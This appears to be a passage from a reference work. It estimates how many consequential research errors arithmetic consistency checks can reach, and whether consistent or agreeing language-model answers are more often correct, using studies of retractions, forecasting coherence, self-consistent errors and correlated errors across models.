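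## What share of consequential research errors the checks can reach

How much a passed check should reassure a reader depends on its reach, the share of consequential errors it can detect. Nobody has measured reach directly, because that would require a complete list of the consequential errors in a large sample of papers. But people have listed errors found in other ways, such as by opening the data file. For each one, one can ask whether a reader with a calculator would have noticed anything wrong.

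### Three factors

A check detects an error only if the paper reports results that it can test, the error leaves a trace in the printed numbers, and the check catches that trace. So reach is the product of three shares:

reach = (errors in papers the check can test) × (those that leave a trace) × (traces the check catches).

Suppose the papers in some field contain 100 consequential errors, and 60 of them are in papers with testable results. Only 12 of the 60 make the printed numbers disagree, and the software catches 10 of those, so its reach is 10%. Perfect software would raise this to 12%. If every paper also had testable results, and one in five errors still made the numbers disagree, reach would be 20%. That is the maximum, because the other 80% of errors leave the printed numbers consistent.

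The first factor depends on what authors report. Brown and Heathers could apply GRIM to only 71 of 260 psychology articles. If consequential errors are equally common in the other articles, GRIM can reach at most 27% of all such errors, even if every error produces an impossible mean. Using several checks helps because they require different inputs. Statcheck, for example, doesn't require whole-number data, and 174 of 220 philosophy papers contained results it could test.

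The third factor can be high. In the comparison with hand-checking described earlier, statcheck caught 29 of 34 real inconsistencies (85%). GRIM can do as well in very small groups but catches nothing in large ones.

The second factor is the hardest to estimate, but there is reason to expect it to be low. A typing mistake can make the reported numbers inconsistent, but it seldom changes the conclusion because the software has already calculated the p-value. Errors that change the conclusion usually enter before the calculations, as in the Johns Hopkins trial, and often leave the reported numbers consistent with each other.

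### Errors behind retractions

Most retractions are not for honest errors. *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributes 57 of 381 (15%) to data errors without misconduct, and *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes 39 of 181 (22%) to honest error. Many of the others involved offenses such as plagiarism, which need not make a paper's results wrong. (The Latin American article counts 114 papers retracted for misconduct, but its five types of misconduct add up to 124. Some papers may have had two types, in which case this failed check is another false alarm.)

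*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* sorts 884 retraction notices by the stage at which something went wrong. The problem was in generating or acquiring the data in 367 of them (42%) and in preparing or analyzing it in 248 (28%). Both counts include the 31 notices that described problems at both stages. The other 300 notices gave unrelated reasons or were too vague to classify.

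The first group includes faulty measurements, misidentified mice and wrong entries for six of a study's subjects. An arithmetic check would rarely detect these, because the wrong data produce ordinary averages. The 248 notices about preparation and analysis are therefore a rough upper limit on what a check could have detected. They make up 28% of all the notices, or 42% of those that could be classified. The true share must be much lower, because this group would also include reversed group labels and similar coding mistakes, which a check could miss too.

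In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) asked 97 researchers about data-management errors that had led to retractions. The most common cause of the errors was inattention, but almost any type of error, at any stage of the work, could lead to a retraction. A check at any single stage would therefore not catch most of these errors.

### Errors visible in the paper

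In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) compiled SPOT, a set of errors for testing language models. They started from authors' explanations for withdrawing preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss flaws in papers. They kept only errors that the original authors had admitted, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

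Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs and 27 were duplicated figures. Another 18 were mismatches between numbers in the text, tables and figures, and four were statistical. The last five were mislabeled materials or flaws in the experiment. An arithmetic check could have caught at most the 18 mismatches and the four statistical errors, or 24% of the total. Even 24% is generous, because the statistical category includes unsuitable tests, which can still give consistent numbers.

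The selection of errors also favors the checks. Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could find only with other papers, outside data or code, so the Johns Hopkins swap would not have qualified. They removed many duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the set. Most of the retractions were for errors in equations or proofs, so arithmetic checks probably do worse on the most serious errors.

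A much larger set comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Of these, 54% were in mathematics and formulas, 31% in explanations and definitions, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references.

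The 9% includes wrong calculations in tables and mismatches between a table and the text, but also faulty captions. Most of the mistakes in all four categories were minor. As in SPOT, the model could report only errors visible in the paper, so the list would not include bugs in the authors' code.

### Errors found by paid reviewers

A program called ERROR pays investigators to find errors in scientific papers, much as software companies pay outsiders to find bugs. Elson, Hussey and colleagues explain in *ERЯOR* that the investigators examine the materials, data and code behind highly cited papers and earn more for finding more serious errors. Authors who agree to take part also receive money if their work proves reliable. Such a search is well suited to estimating what share of consequential errors consistency checks can reach, because the investigators don't rely on the printed numbers.

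By 2024, authors had agreed to take part in the program for only 17 of 134 selected papers, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. People who doubt their own work are presumably less likely to agree, so the 17 papers may have fewer errors than most.

*Bounty hunting for blunders*, in The Transmitter, reports that ERROR's first review found a coding mistake in a figure and some miscopied values, none of which affected the results. ERROR also found rounding problems and a typo in the degrees of freedom in a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues, and slips such as reporting 38 predictors instead of 40 in a 2017 paper on romantic desire. A reader might have caught some of these errors by checking the printed numbers, but none mattered to the conclusions.

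The next case, a 2020 paper on well-being during the covid pandemic, was more serious. The paper said that it corrected for multiple testing, which means requiring stronger evidence from each test because some of many tests will look significant by chance. ERROR found that the results in the article itself were uncorrected, and that 11 of the 42 significant results would not have remained significant after correction. A reader with exact p-values for all the tests could have discovered this. The reviewer also found duplicate participant numbers in the data, which no reader could have seen in the article. Neither problem overturned the paper's main conclusions.

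Only one of the five reviews found an error that affected a main conclusion. A 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues reported that police killed a disproportionate number of Black people in regions where White residents showed more implicit racial prejudice. The paper measured the disproportion by subtracting one percentage from another, and ERROR concluded that this method did not properly adjust for the Black share of the population.

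Subtracting the Black share of the population from the Black share of people killed by police can mislead. Suppose police everywhere kill Black people at twice the rate per head of other people. In a region that is 5% Black, about 9.5% of those killed will be Black, a difference of 4.5 points. In a region that is 30% Black, about 46% will be, a difference of 16 points. The second region looks much worse, although the relative risk is the same in both.

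The link to prejudice was no longer significant with a better adjustment, though a link to stereotypes about weapons remained. Arithmetic checks can't catch an error like this, because software can calculate the wrong quantity correctly. One major error is too few to estimate a percentage, but it fits the expectation that errors serious enough to change a conclusion tend to leave the printed numbers consistent.

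Reanalysis projects are larger but harder to use. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) announced the results of SCORE, in which 865 researchers tested the credibility of social and behavioral science. When the team had to write its own code to analyze a paper's data, it got exactly the same results less than half the time (The New York Times, 2026). This shows how much a printed paper leaves out, but a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. The original researchers may have excluded a few participants for good reasons without describing how.

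### An estimate of reach

The table gives upper limits, because some errors of a suitable type would still leave no trace.

| Set | Size | How people selected it | Errors an arithmetic check could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical retraction notices | 884 notices | Retracted papers in clinical and translational research | At most 28%, or 42% of those with a classifiable error |
| SPOT | 91 errors in 83 papers | Authors admitted the error, and it was visible in the paper | At most 24% |
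| AI papers | About 11,700 reported mistakes in 2,500 papers | A language model reported them in randomly chosen papers | At most about 9%, mostly minor |
| Bug-bounty reviews | Five papers | Highly cited papers whose authors agreed | Some of the lesser errors, but not the one that affected a main conclusion |

These sets don't separate the first two factors, so each percentage is a limit on their product. An optimistic estimate multiplies the 24% from SPOT by statcheck's 85% success rate in catching traces, which gives a reach of about 20%. A pessimistic estimate starts with the 28% of retraction notices that described problems in preparing or analyzing data, assumes that one in ten of those left a trace, and applies the same 85%, which gives about 2%.

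Together, arithmetic checks therefore probably reach between 2% and 20% of consequential errors. This range is this reference's estimate, and the one-in-ten figure is a guess. The checks should reach a larger share of errors in psychology, where papers often study small groups and report complete test results, than in fields where papers rarely do either.

The true figure may be near the bottom of the range, because every set contains only errors that somebody noticed. People tend to notice impossible numbers but may miss a consistent error for decades. Fraud could be an exception, since careless forgers sometimes publish impossible tables. But Carlisle seldom found false data when he had only the summary tables.

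### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which covered 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of GDP, and grew by an average of between 2.8% and 4.1% a year at lower levels of debt. The paper was the only evidence on how debt affects growth that Congressman Paul Ryan cited in his 2013 budget plan, and the UK's finance minister, George Osborne, often cited it too.

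Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from data on the two economists' website. They failed because the website didn't specify which data series, years and methods Reinhart and Rogoff had used. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

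For debt above 90%, the spreadsheet averaged growth figures for seven countries: 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for Ireland, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −7.9% for New Zealand, 2.4% for the UK and −2.0% for the US. The result is −0.1%, which matches the printed average. Belgium's 2.6% should have been the eighth figure, but readers could not tell from the printed average that a country was missing.

Two deliberate choices lowered the average more than the famous spreadsheet error did. Reinhart and Rogoff left out the high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also gave every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand was left with one year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (miscopied as 7.9%), and that year counted as much as 19 years in the UK.

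| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| With the spreadsheet error alone | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years alone | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country alone | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| With the spreadsheet error as well | 0.0% |
| With New Zealand's miscopied figure as well | −0.1% |

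If Reinhart and Rogoff had corrected only the spreadsheet formula, growth would still have seemed to collapse at high debt. The formula error was therefore consequential only in combination with other problems. Whether the weighting was an error is also debatable. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but rejected the criticism of their weights. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere.

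The original work had one visible inconsistency. For debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, a bar chart showed growth of about 3.4%, while an appendix table gave 2.8%. Both gave −0.1% for the highest level of debt, so the mismatch didn't point to the important errors. But it would have given a reader who noticed it good reason to ask for the spreadsheet in 2010 rather than 2013.

### What a pass is worth

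Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that a paper has a consequential error, and let *s* be the check's reach. If there are no false alarms, a share *ps* of all papers fail and 1 − *ps* pass. The papers that pass include a share *p*(1 − *s*) with errors that the check missed. So the probability that a paper has a consequential error after a pass is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 papers have consequential errors. A check with a reach of 10% fails 20 of them and passes 980 papers, of which 180 (18.4%) are wrong. With a reach of 60%, it fails 120 and passes 880, of which 80 (9.1%) are wrong.

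| Reach of the check | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The 20% starting chance that a study is wrong is an assumption. But if a check can reach only an estimated 2% to 20% of consequential errors, a pass changes that chance little. Someone who won't rely on a treatment when there is a one-in-five chance that the study is wrong should hardly change her mind when a pass lowers the chance to one in six.

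In practice, checks also fail papers for harmless typos. This doesn't change the result if such typos are equally common in papers with and without consequential errors, because these failures then remove the same share of each group.

Running more arithmetic checks soon stops helping. A second check may catch a trace that the first one missed, but no arithmetic check can catch an error that left no trace. If 20% of papers contain a consequential error and only 20% of those errors leave a trace, a paper that passes every check still has at least a 16.7% chance of containing one.

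The same numbers look better to a journal editor. A check with a reach of 10% finds 20 seriously flawed papers among 1,000, and the software runs in seconds. Running it before publication may be well worthwhile, even though passing the check makes the other 980 papers hardly more trustworthy.

### Checking by language models

Language models can help the checks reach more errors because they can read any paper and follow its argument as well as its arithmetic. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to list possible mistakes, then to re-examine each one and discard false alarms.

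One paper claimed that its method never gives two different networks the same output. The proof assumed that networks with the same output must have the same end points. But the method pools the values from the end points without recording which end point each value came from, so two networks with different end points could have the same pooled values. No arithmetic check would find this flaw, although it is visible in the proof.

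Models can also use outside knowledge. Another paper said that it used the first 15 million pairs of a dataset containing 30 million. These figures are consistent with each other, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs. GPT-5 flagged the error without a search tool, so it must have learned the dataset's size in training. Such knowledge lets a model catch errors that internal checks can't, but these corrections are only as reliable as the model's memory.

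To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 54% of cross-reference mistakes to 67% of mathematical ones. Planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, which the authors and peer reviewers have already missed. In an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah, summarized in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found seven of 13 planted errors. The best model that Son and colleagues tested a year later, OpenAI's o3, found only 21% of the real errors in SPOT.

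Newer systems do better, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports tests on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. It concludes that a single request to a model would have caught more than half of them.

Comparing this with o3's 21% would exaggerate the progress, because o3 was already much better at equations than at duplicated figures. With four attempts, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. The retraction notices may also be in newer models' training data, since SPOT uses papers published from 2024 onward.

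Outside mathematics, information missing from the paper still limits what a model can find. If half of the consequential errors in a field are visible in the papers and a model finds 60% of those, it finds 30% of all consequential errors. In pure mathematics, almost everything is on the page, so the share might approach 60%. In a clinical trial with faulty measurements or reversed groups, the model may have no more to work with than a reader with a calculator. The SCORE team also tested whether AI could predict which findings would replicate, and The New York Times reported that the predictions were only somewhat better than random.

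The checker has a wider reach but is less sound. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. The other 53 were false alarms. The team was judging its own tool, so independent reviewers might have confirmed fewer.

Son and colleagues found that only 6% of the errors o3 reported matched one listed in SPOT. That figure is probably too low, because they counted real but unlisted errors as false alarms. They thought such errors were highly unlikely, but if the 83% holds for all the AI papers, the checker found an average of nearly four real mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

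GPT-5 reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so the presence of a reported mistake does almost nothing to distinguish one paper from another. It reported potentially substantive mistakes in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared. But "substantive" included anything that might confuse a typical reader, a much broader category than mistakes that change the main conclusion. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model classified 76 as substantive and the human reviewers classified 86, but both classified only 62 of the same mistakes that way.

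False alarms make both a flag and a pass less informative. Suppose a model flags 60% of papers with consequential errors and 20% of the others. Among 1,000 papers, 200 of them with consequential errors, it flags 120 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800, so a flagged paper has only a 43% chance of containing a consequential error. Of the 720 papers that pass, 80 contain one, or 11.1%. If the model caught the same 120 papers without any false alarms, that share would be 9.1%.

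A person can restore soundness by confirming each flag, but the expertise this takes depends on the flag. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a table and the text give different numbers, but confirming that a proof fails requires understanding the proof. A layperson who can't understand it must again choose which expert to trust, in this case the paper's author or the machine that flagged the error.

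## Whether consistent AI answers are more often right

When nobody can grade a language model's answers, people can still check them for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But someone deciding whether to rely on a model also needs to know how often its answers are right when they are consistent.

Fluri and colleagues seem to have been the first to run such checks systematically on questions that people can't answer reliably. They chose chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Software testers had long used the method, and other researchers had tried a similar legal test on simpler models.

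### Chess, forecasts and bail

The best chess programs play far better than any person, so people can't reliably say whether a program has rated a position correctly. But even a beginner can see that some positions are equivalent. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it by 90 degrees makes no difference to the game. Similarly, if a player has only one legal move, the position must be worth the same before and after it.

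The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues took 200,000 random positions without pawns and compared Leela's ratings of each one after several rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180.

Such failures are rare, but they can lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White threaten checkmate.

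Leela became more consistent when it searched more, though slowly. Eight times as much searching reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that gradually altered positions to make Leela contradict itself found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. A strong model that passes thousands of random tests may therefore still fail on carefully chosen positions.

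To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models from 2023 about events up to 2050. The table shows how often each model had what they called a strong violation.

| Check | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite miss 100% by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get chances more than 20 points apart | 30.8% | 12.5% |
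| Order over time | Forecasts for successive years are clearly out of order, such as a 100-meter record that gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Two ways to calculate the chance that both of two events happen differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule implies that the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of B, times the chance of A if B happens, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4's rate of strong violations was 58.8% on this check and 10.9% on negation, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the standard for this check is stricter. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a gap of 4 points is enough for a strong violation.

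The models choose their words partly at random, which alone could make their answers inconsistent. To test this, the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase check.

The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each one, the researchers made ten altered versions with a better or worse criminal record and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record got worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that this rate was low because each case contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. A simple rule can be consistent and still be bad, since a model that denied bail to everyone would have had no inconsistencies of this kind.

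### The guaranteed cost of incoherence

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 60% chance is sure to lose some accuracy. Suppose we add up the squared errors of the two forecasts, counting whatever happens as 1 and whatever doesn't as 0. If the event happens, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't happen, the errors swap and the total is the same. A forecaster who said 50% for both would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better whatever happens.

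The same is true of any pair that doesn't add up to 100%. Let the two forecasts be *p* and *q*, with *p* + *q* = 1 + *d*. Subtracting *d*/2 from each makes them coherent. If the event happens, the total changes from

(1 − *p*)² + *q*² to (1 − *p* + *d*/2)² + (*q* − *d*/2)²,

and expanding the brackets shows that the second total is smaller by exactly *d*²/2. The saving is the same if the event doesn't happen. In the example, *d* is 0.2 and the saving is 0.02.

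This guaranteed loss is usually small compared with the cost of not knowing what will happen.

| Chance given to the event and its opposite | Coherent? | Total squared error if the event happens | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 15% | No | 0.025 | 1.625 |
| 99% and 1% | Yes | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |

A forecaster who always says 50% is coherent but gives no information about which events will happen. One who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen is also coherent, but their total error is close to the maximum of 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance of happening and a 15% chance of not happening is incoherent, but if the event happens, those forecasts are far more accurate than 50% and 50%. Incoherence proves that a better pair of forecasts was available, but it doesn't show which of two forecasters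 to trust.

### Betting against a forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures incoherence by how much money a trader could make from it. In its example, a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If the forecaster would buy bets at those odds, a trader could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

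Their actual measure uses a type of market in which a trader earns log(new probability) − log(old probability) for changing the forecast of an event that then happens. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities that it won't. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. When the forecasts for an event and its opposite are *p* and *q*, it equals

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

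A coherent pair of forecasts, which adds up to 100%, scores zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. The higher score makes sense for a gambler, because the 11% chance implied by the 89% forecast is 11 times the other forecast of 1%, while 60% is only a little more than 50%.

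The team then compared the consistency of models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with their accuracy. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all with outcomes they already knew. The table gives the correlation for some of their ten checks. A positive number means that forecasters with smaller violations tended to be more accurate.

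| Check | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And: the chance of both events fits the chance of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

One reason for the differences may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, then the chance of both is 25%, but the forecaster still says 50%.

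Only about a dozen forecasters took part, many of them the same model with different instructions, so a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. The 0.92 may also be partly due to chance, since it is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions). But the conditional check, which produced the 0.92, gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.87 in its other three comparisons, so its link with accuracy is probably real for these models.

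Paleka and colleagues add that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They compared the models' forecasting errors with their errors on MMLU, a general exam unrelated to forecasting, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The trading measure of consistency predicted forecasting ability only slightly better than the exam did. A second consistency measure, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly with forecasting errors, at 0.85 on the website questions and 0.66 on the news questions.

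These correlations can help someone choose between forecasters. They don't show that a given model's consistent forecasts are more accurate than its other forecasts, and making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question several times. If it gives different answers, some of them must be wrong. If it always gives the same answer, many users take this as a sign that the answer is right.

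Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that pass this check. They asked each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, the largest about 70 times the size of the smallest. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more.

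Repeating the question may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and varies its answer on 20 of those, while a larger model gets 10 wrong and varies its answer on 5 of those. Repeating the question can expose 80% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the larger model's.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since the detector relies on disagreement and the answers in a self-consistent error agree.

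Other methods also had trouble with self-consistent errors. A small classifier that the team trained to recognize errors from a model's activations scored 86% to 96% on errors that varied but 75% to 86% on self-consistent ones. Adding activations from a second model raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 81% and 93%. Tan and colleagues had expected a second model to help because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

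Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's answers are right when they are consistent. He analyzed the work of 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. One set of questions, GPQA Diamond, has difficult science questions with four answer options each.

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Most common answer is right, all questions | Most common answer is right when at least 80% of the answers agree |
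|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, with at least 80% of them matching in 77% of cases, but its consistency was the weakest sign of accuracy. It was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its answers matched. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from a tendency to pick certain positions in the list.

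Agreement was usually a better guide on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Two wrong answers seldom match by chance when there are a thousand possibilities.

Newer models know more than GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025. But in a smaller exploratory test by Ding on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model was also overconfident.

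### Consistent models with more mistakes

The correlations for forecasters suggest that a buyer should prefer the more consistent of two models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite in medicine. They tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own earlier work. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question.

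The researchers compared these results with a list of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes made by language models. More consistent models were more likely to repeat the mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, after adjusting for scores on a medical exam (p = .036).

With only ten models, this result could depend on a few of them. It could also reflect a habit of approving answers rather than consistency, because these tests count a model as consistent when it approves its own earlier output. A model that approves nearly everything it reads would score well, and it might also let medical mistakes through. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this habit from real consistency. The result also became much weaker when they removed a single test, in which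 the model had to judge a correct answer with an incomplete explanation.

Within any one model, consistency on a medical topic did not predict mistakes on that topic (p = .66). Users therefore can't use a model's consistency score to decide which topics to trust it on.

### When several models agree

If different models make different mistakes, asking several of them should help. The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found seems to support this, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how often Llama makes self-consistent errors overall. If it made them on 3% of all questions, for example, it would be about three times as likely as usual to make one on a question where Qwen had, and its error would be the same as Qwen's.

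Newer models share many more of their mistakes, at least in some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs with known correct choices, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

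Agreement between two judges raises a user's confidence less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge is right 92% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs, and when they agree they are right more than 99% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 95% of the time.

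Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of independent votes is about 1.4 for the three newest models and 3.5 for a panel of ten votes from smaller and older models, with a correlation of 0.21. It measures how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

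Using models from different companies didn't help much, because errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak models (0.07), so mixing them gave more independent votes, but weak judges are also wrong more often. A vote by the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11. On a second set, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

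The difference between strong and weak models may partly explain the 9.6%, since Tan and colleagues compared two models of very different sizes. Their questions also had no list of options, so the models had more ways to be wrong than judges choosing between two answers, who must agree whenever both are wrong.

Other studies also find shared errors:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) | Standard test questions, hundreds of models | Models often agree when both are wrong, and more accurate models do so more |
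| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 568 forecasting questions; GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Average error correlation of 0.77 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Multiple-choice questions, 15 models | Models that are wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates, 15 small models | Average error correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 when extreme values count for less |

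In the Colombian test, a vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without an answer key had no sure way to tell which model was right on a given question.

Some of these correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. People's forecasting errors are correlated too, though *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3.

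*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong options on multiple-choice tests attract almost every model, so researchers should compare two models' agreement with how tempting each option is. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that much of the shared pattern in models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, and little of it remained after the researchers reordered the options.

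These corrections matter mainly for explaining why models give the same wrong answers. A shared wrong answer misleads users whatever its cause, but shuffling the answer options is an easy way to remove one cause.

Agreement between models can still be a useful signal. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* also reports that two large models flagged a small model's errors better than 100 repeated answers from the small model did. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The researchers judged that two of the six were not real shared errors, and traced the other four to conventions or assumptions that all the models had in common.

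The 198 problems include those on which the panel disagreed, so someone who relies on its unanimous answers faces a higher error rate than 6 out of 198. If the panel was unanimous on 120 problems, for example, 5% of its unanimous answers were wrong. That would still be far below GPT-4.1's 48% error rate when it mostly agreed with itself, though the models on the panel may also have known more.

### Contradictions inside an answer

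A long answer can also contradict itself, and another model can look for the contradiction. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well this works on 1,646 documents and chains of reasoning, 538 of which contained a labeled contradiction. Their strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, scored 77.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is the average of two rates: the share of contradictions the judge caught and the share of clean texts it passed.

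Cheaper judges often missed contradictions. A model called jev, which picks from a fixed list of verdicts instead of writing text, missed 49% of the contradictions in documents and 81% of those in step-by-step reasoning. It still scored 69.0% overall because it rarely flagged contradictions that weren't there.

The test measures how well judges find existing contradictions. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers contain a contradiction, and a text in the clean group could still contain a false statement. As with the arithmetic checks on papers, even a perfect judge would miss errors that leave no contradiction.

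Liu and colleagues also asked the judges to find claims that contradict known facts, which requires outside knowledge. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.6% on that task, slightly better than on internal contradictions. The two tasks used different texts, so this doesn't prove that false facts are easier to find. But it doesn't support the idea that a strong model should find internal contradictions more easily because everything it needs is on the page.

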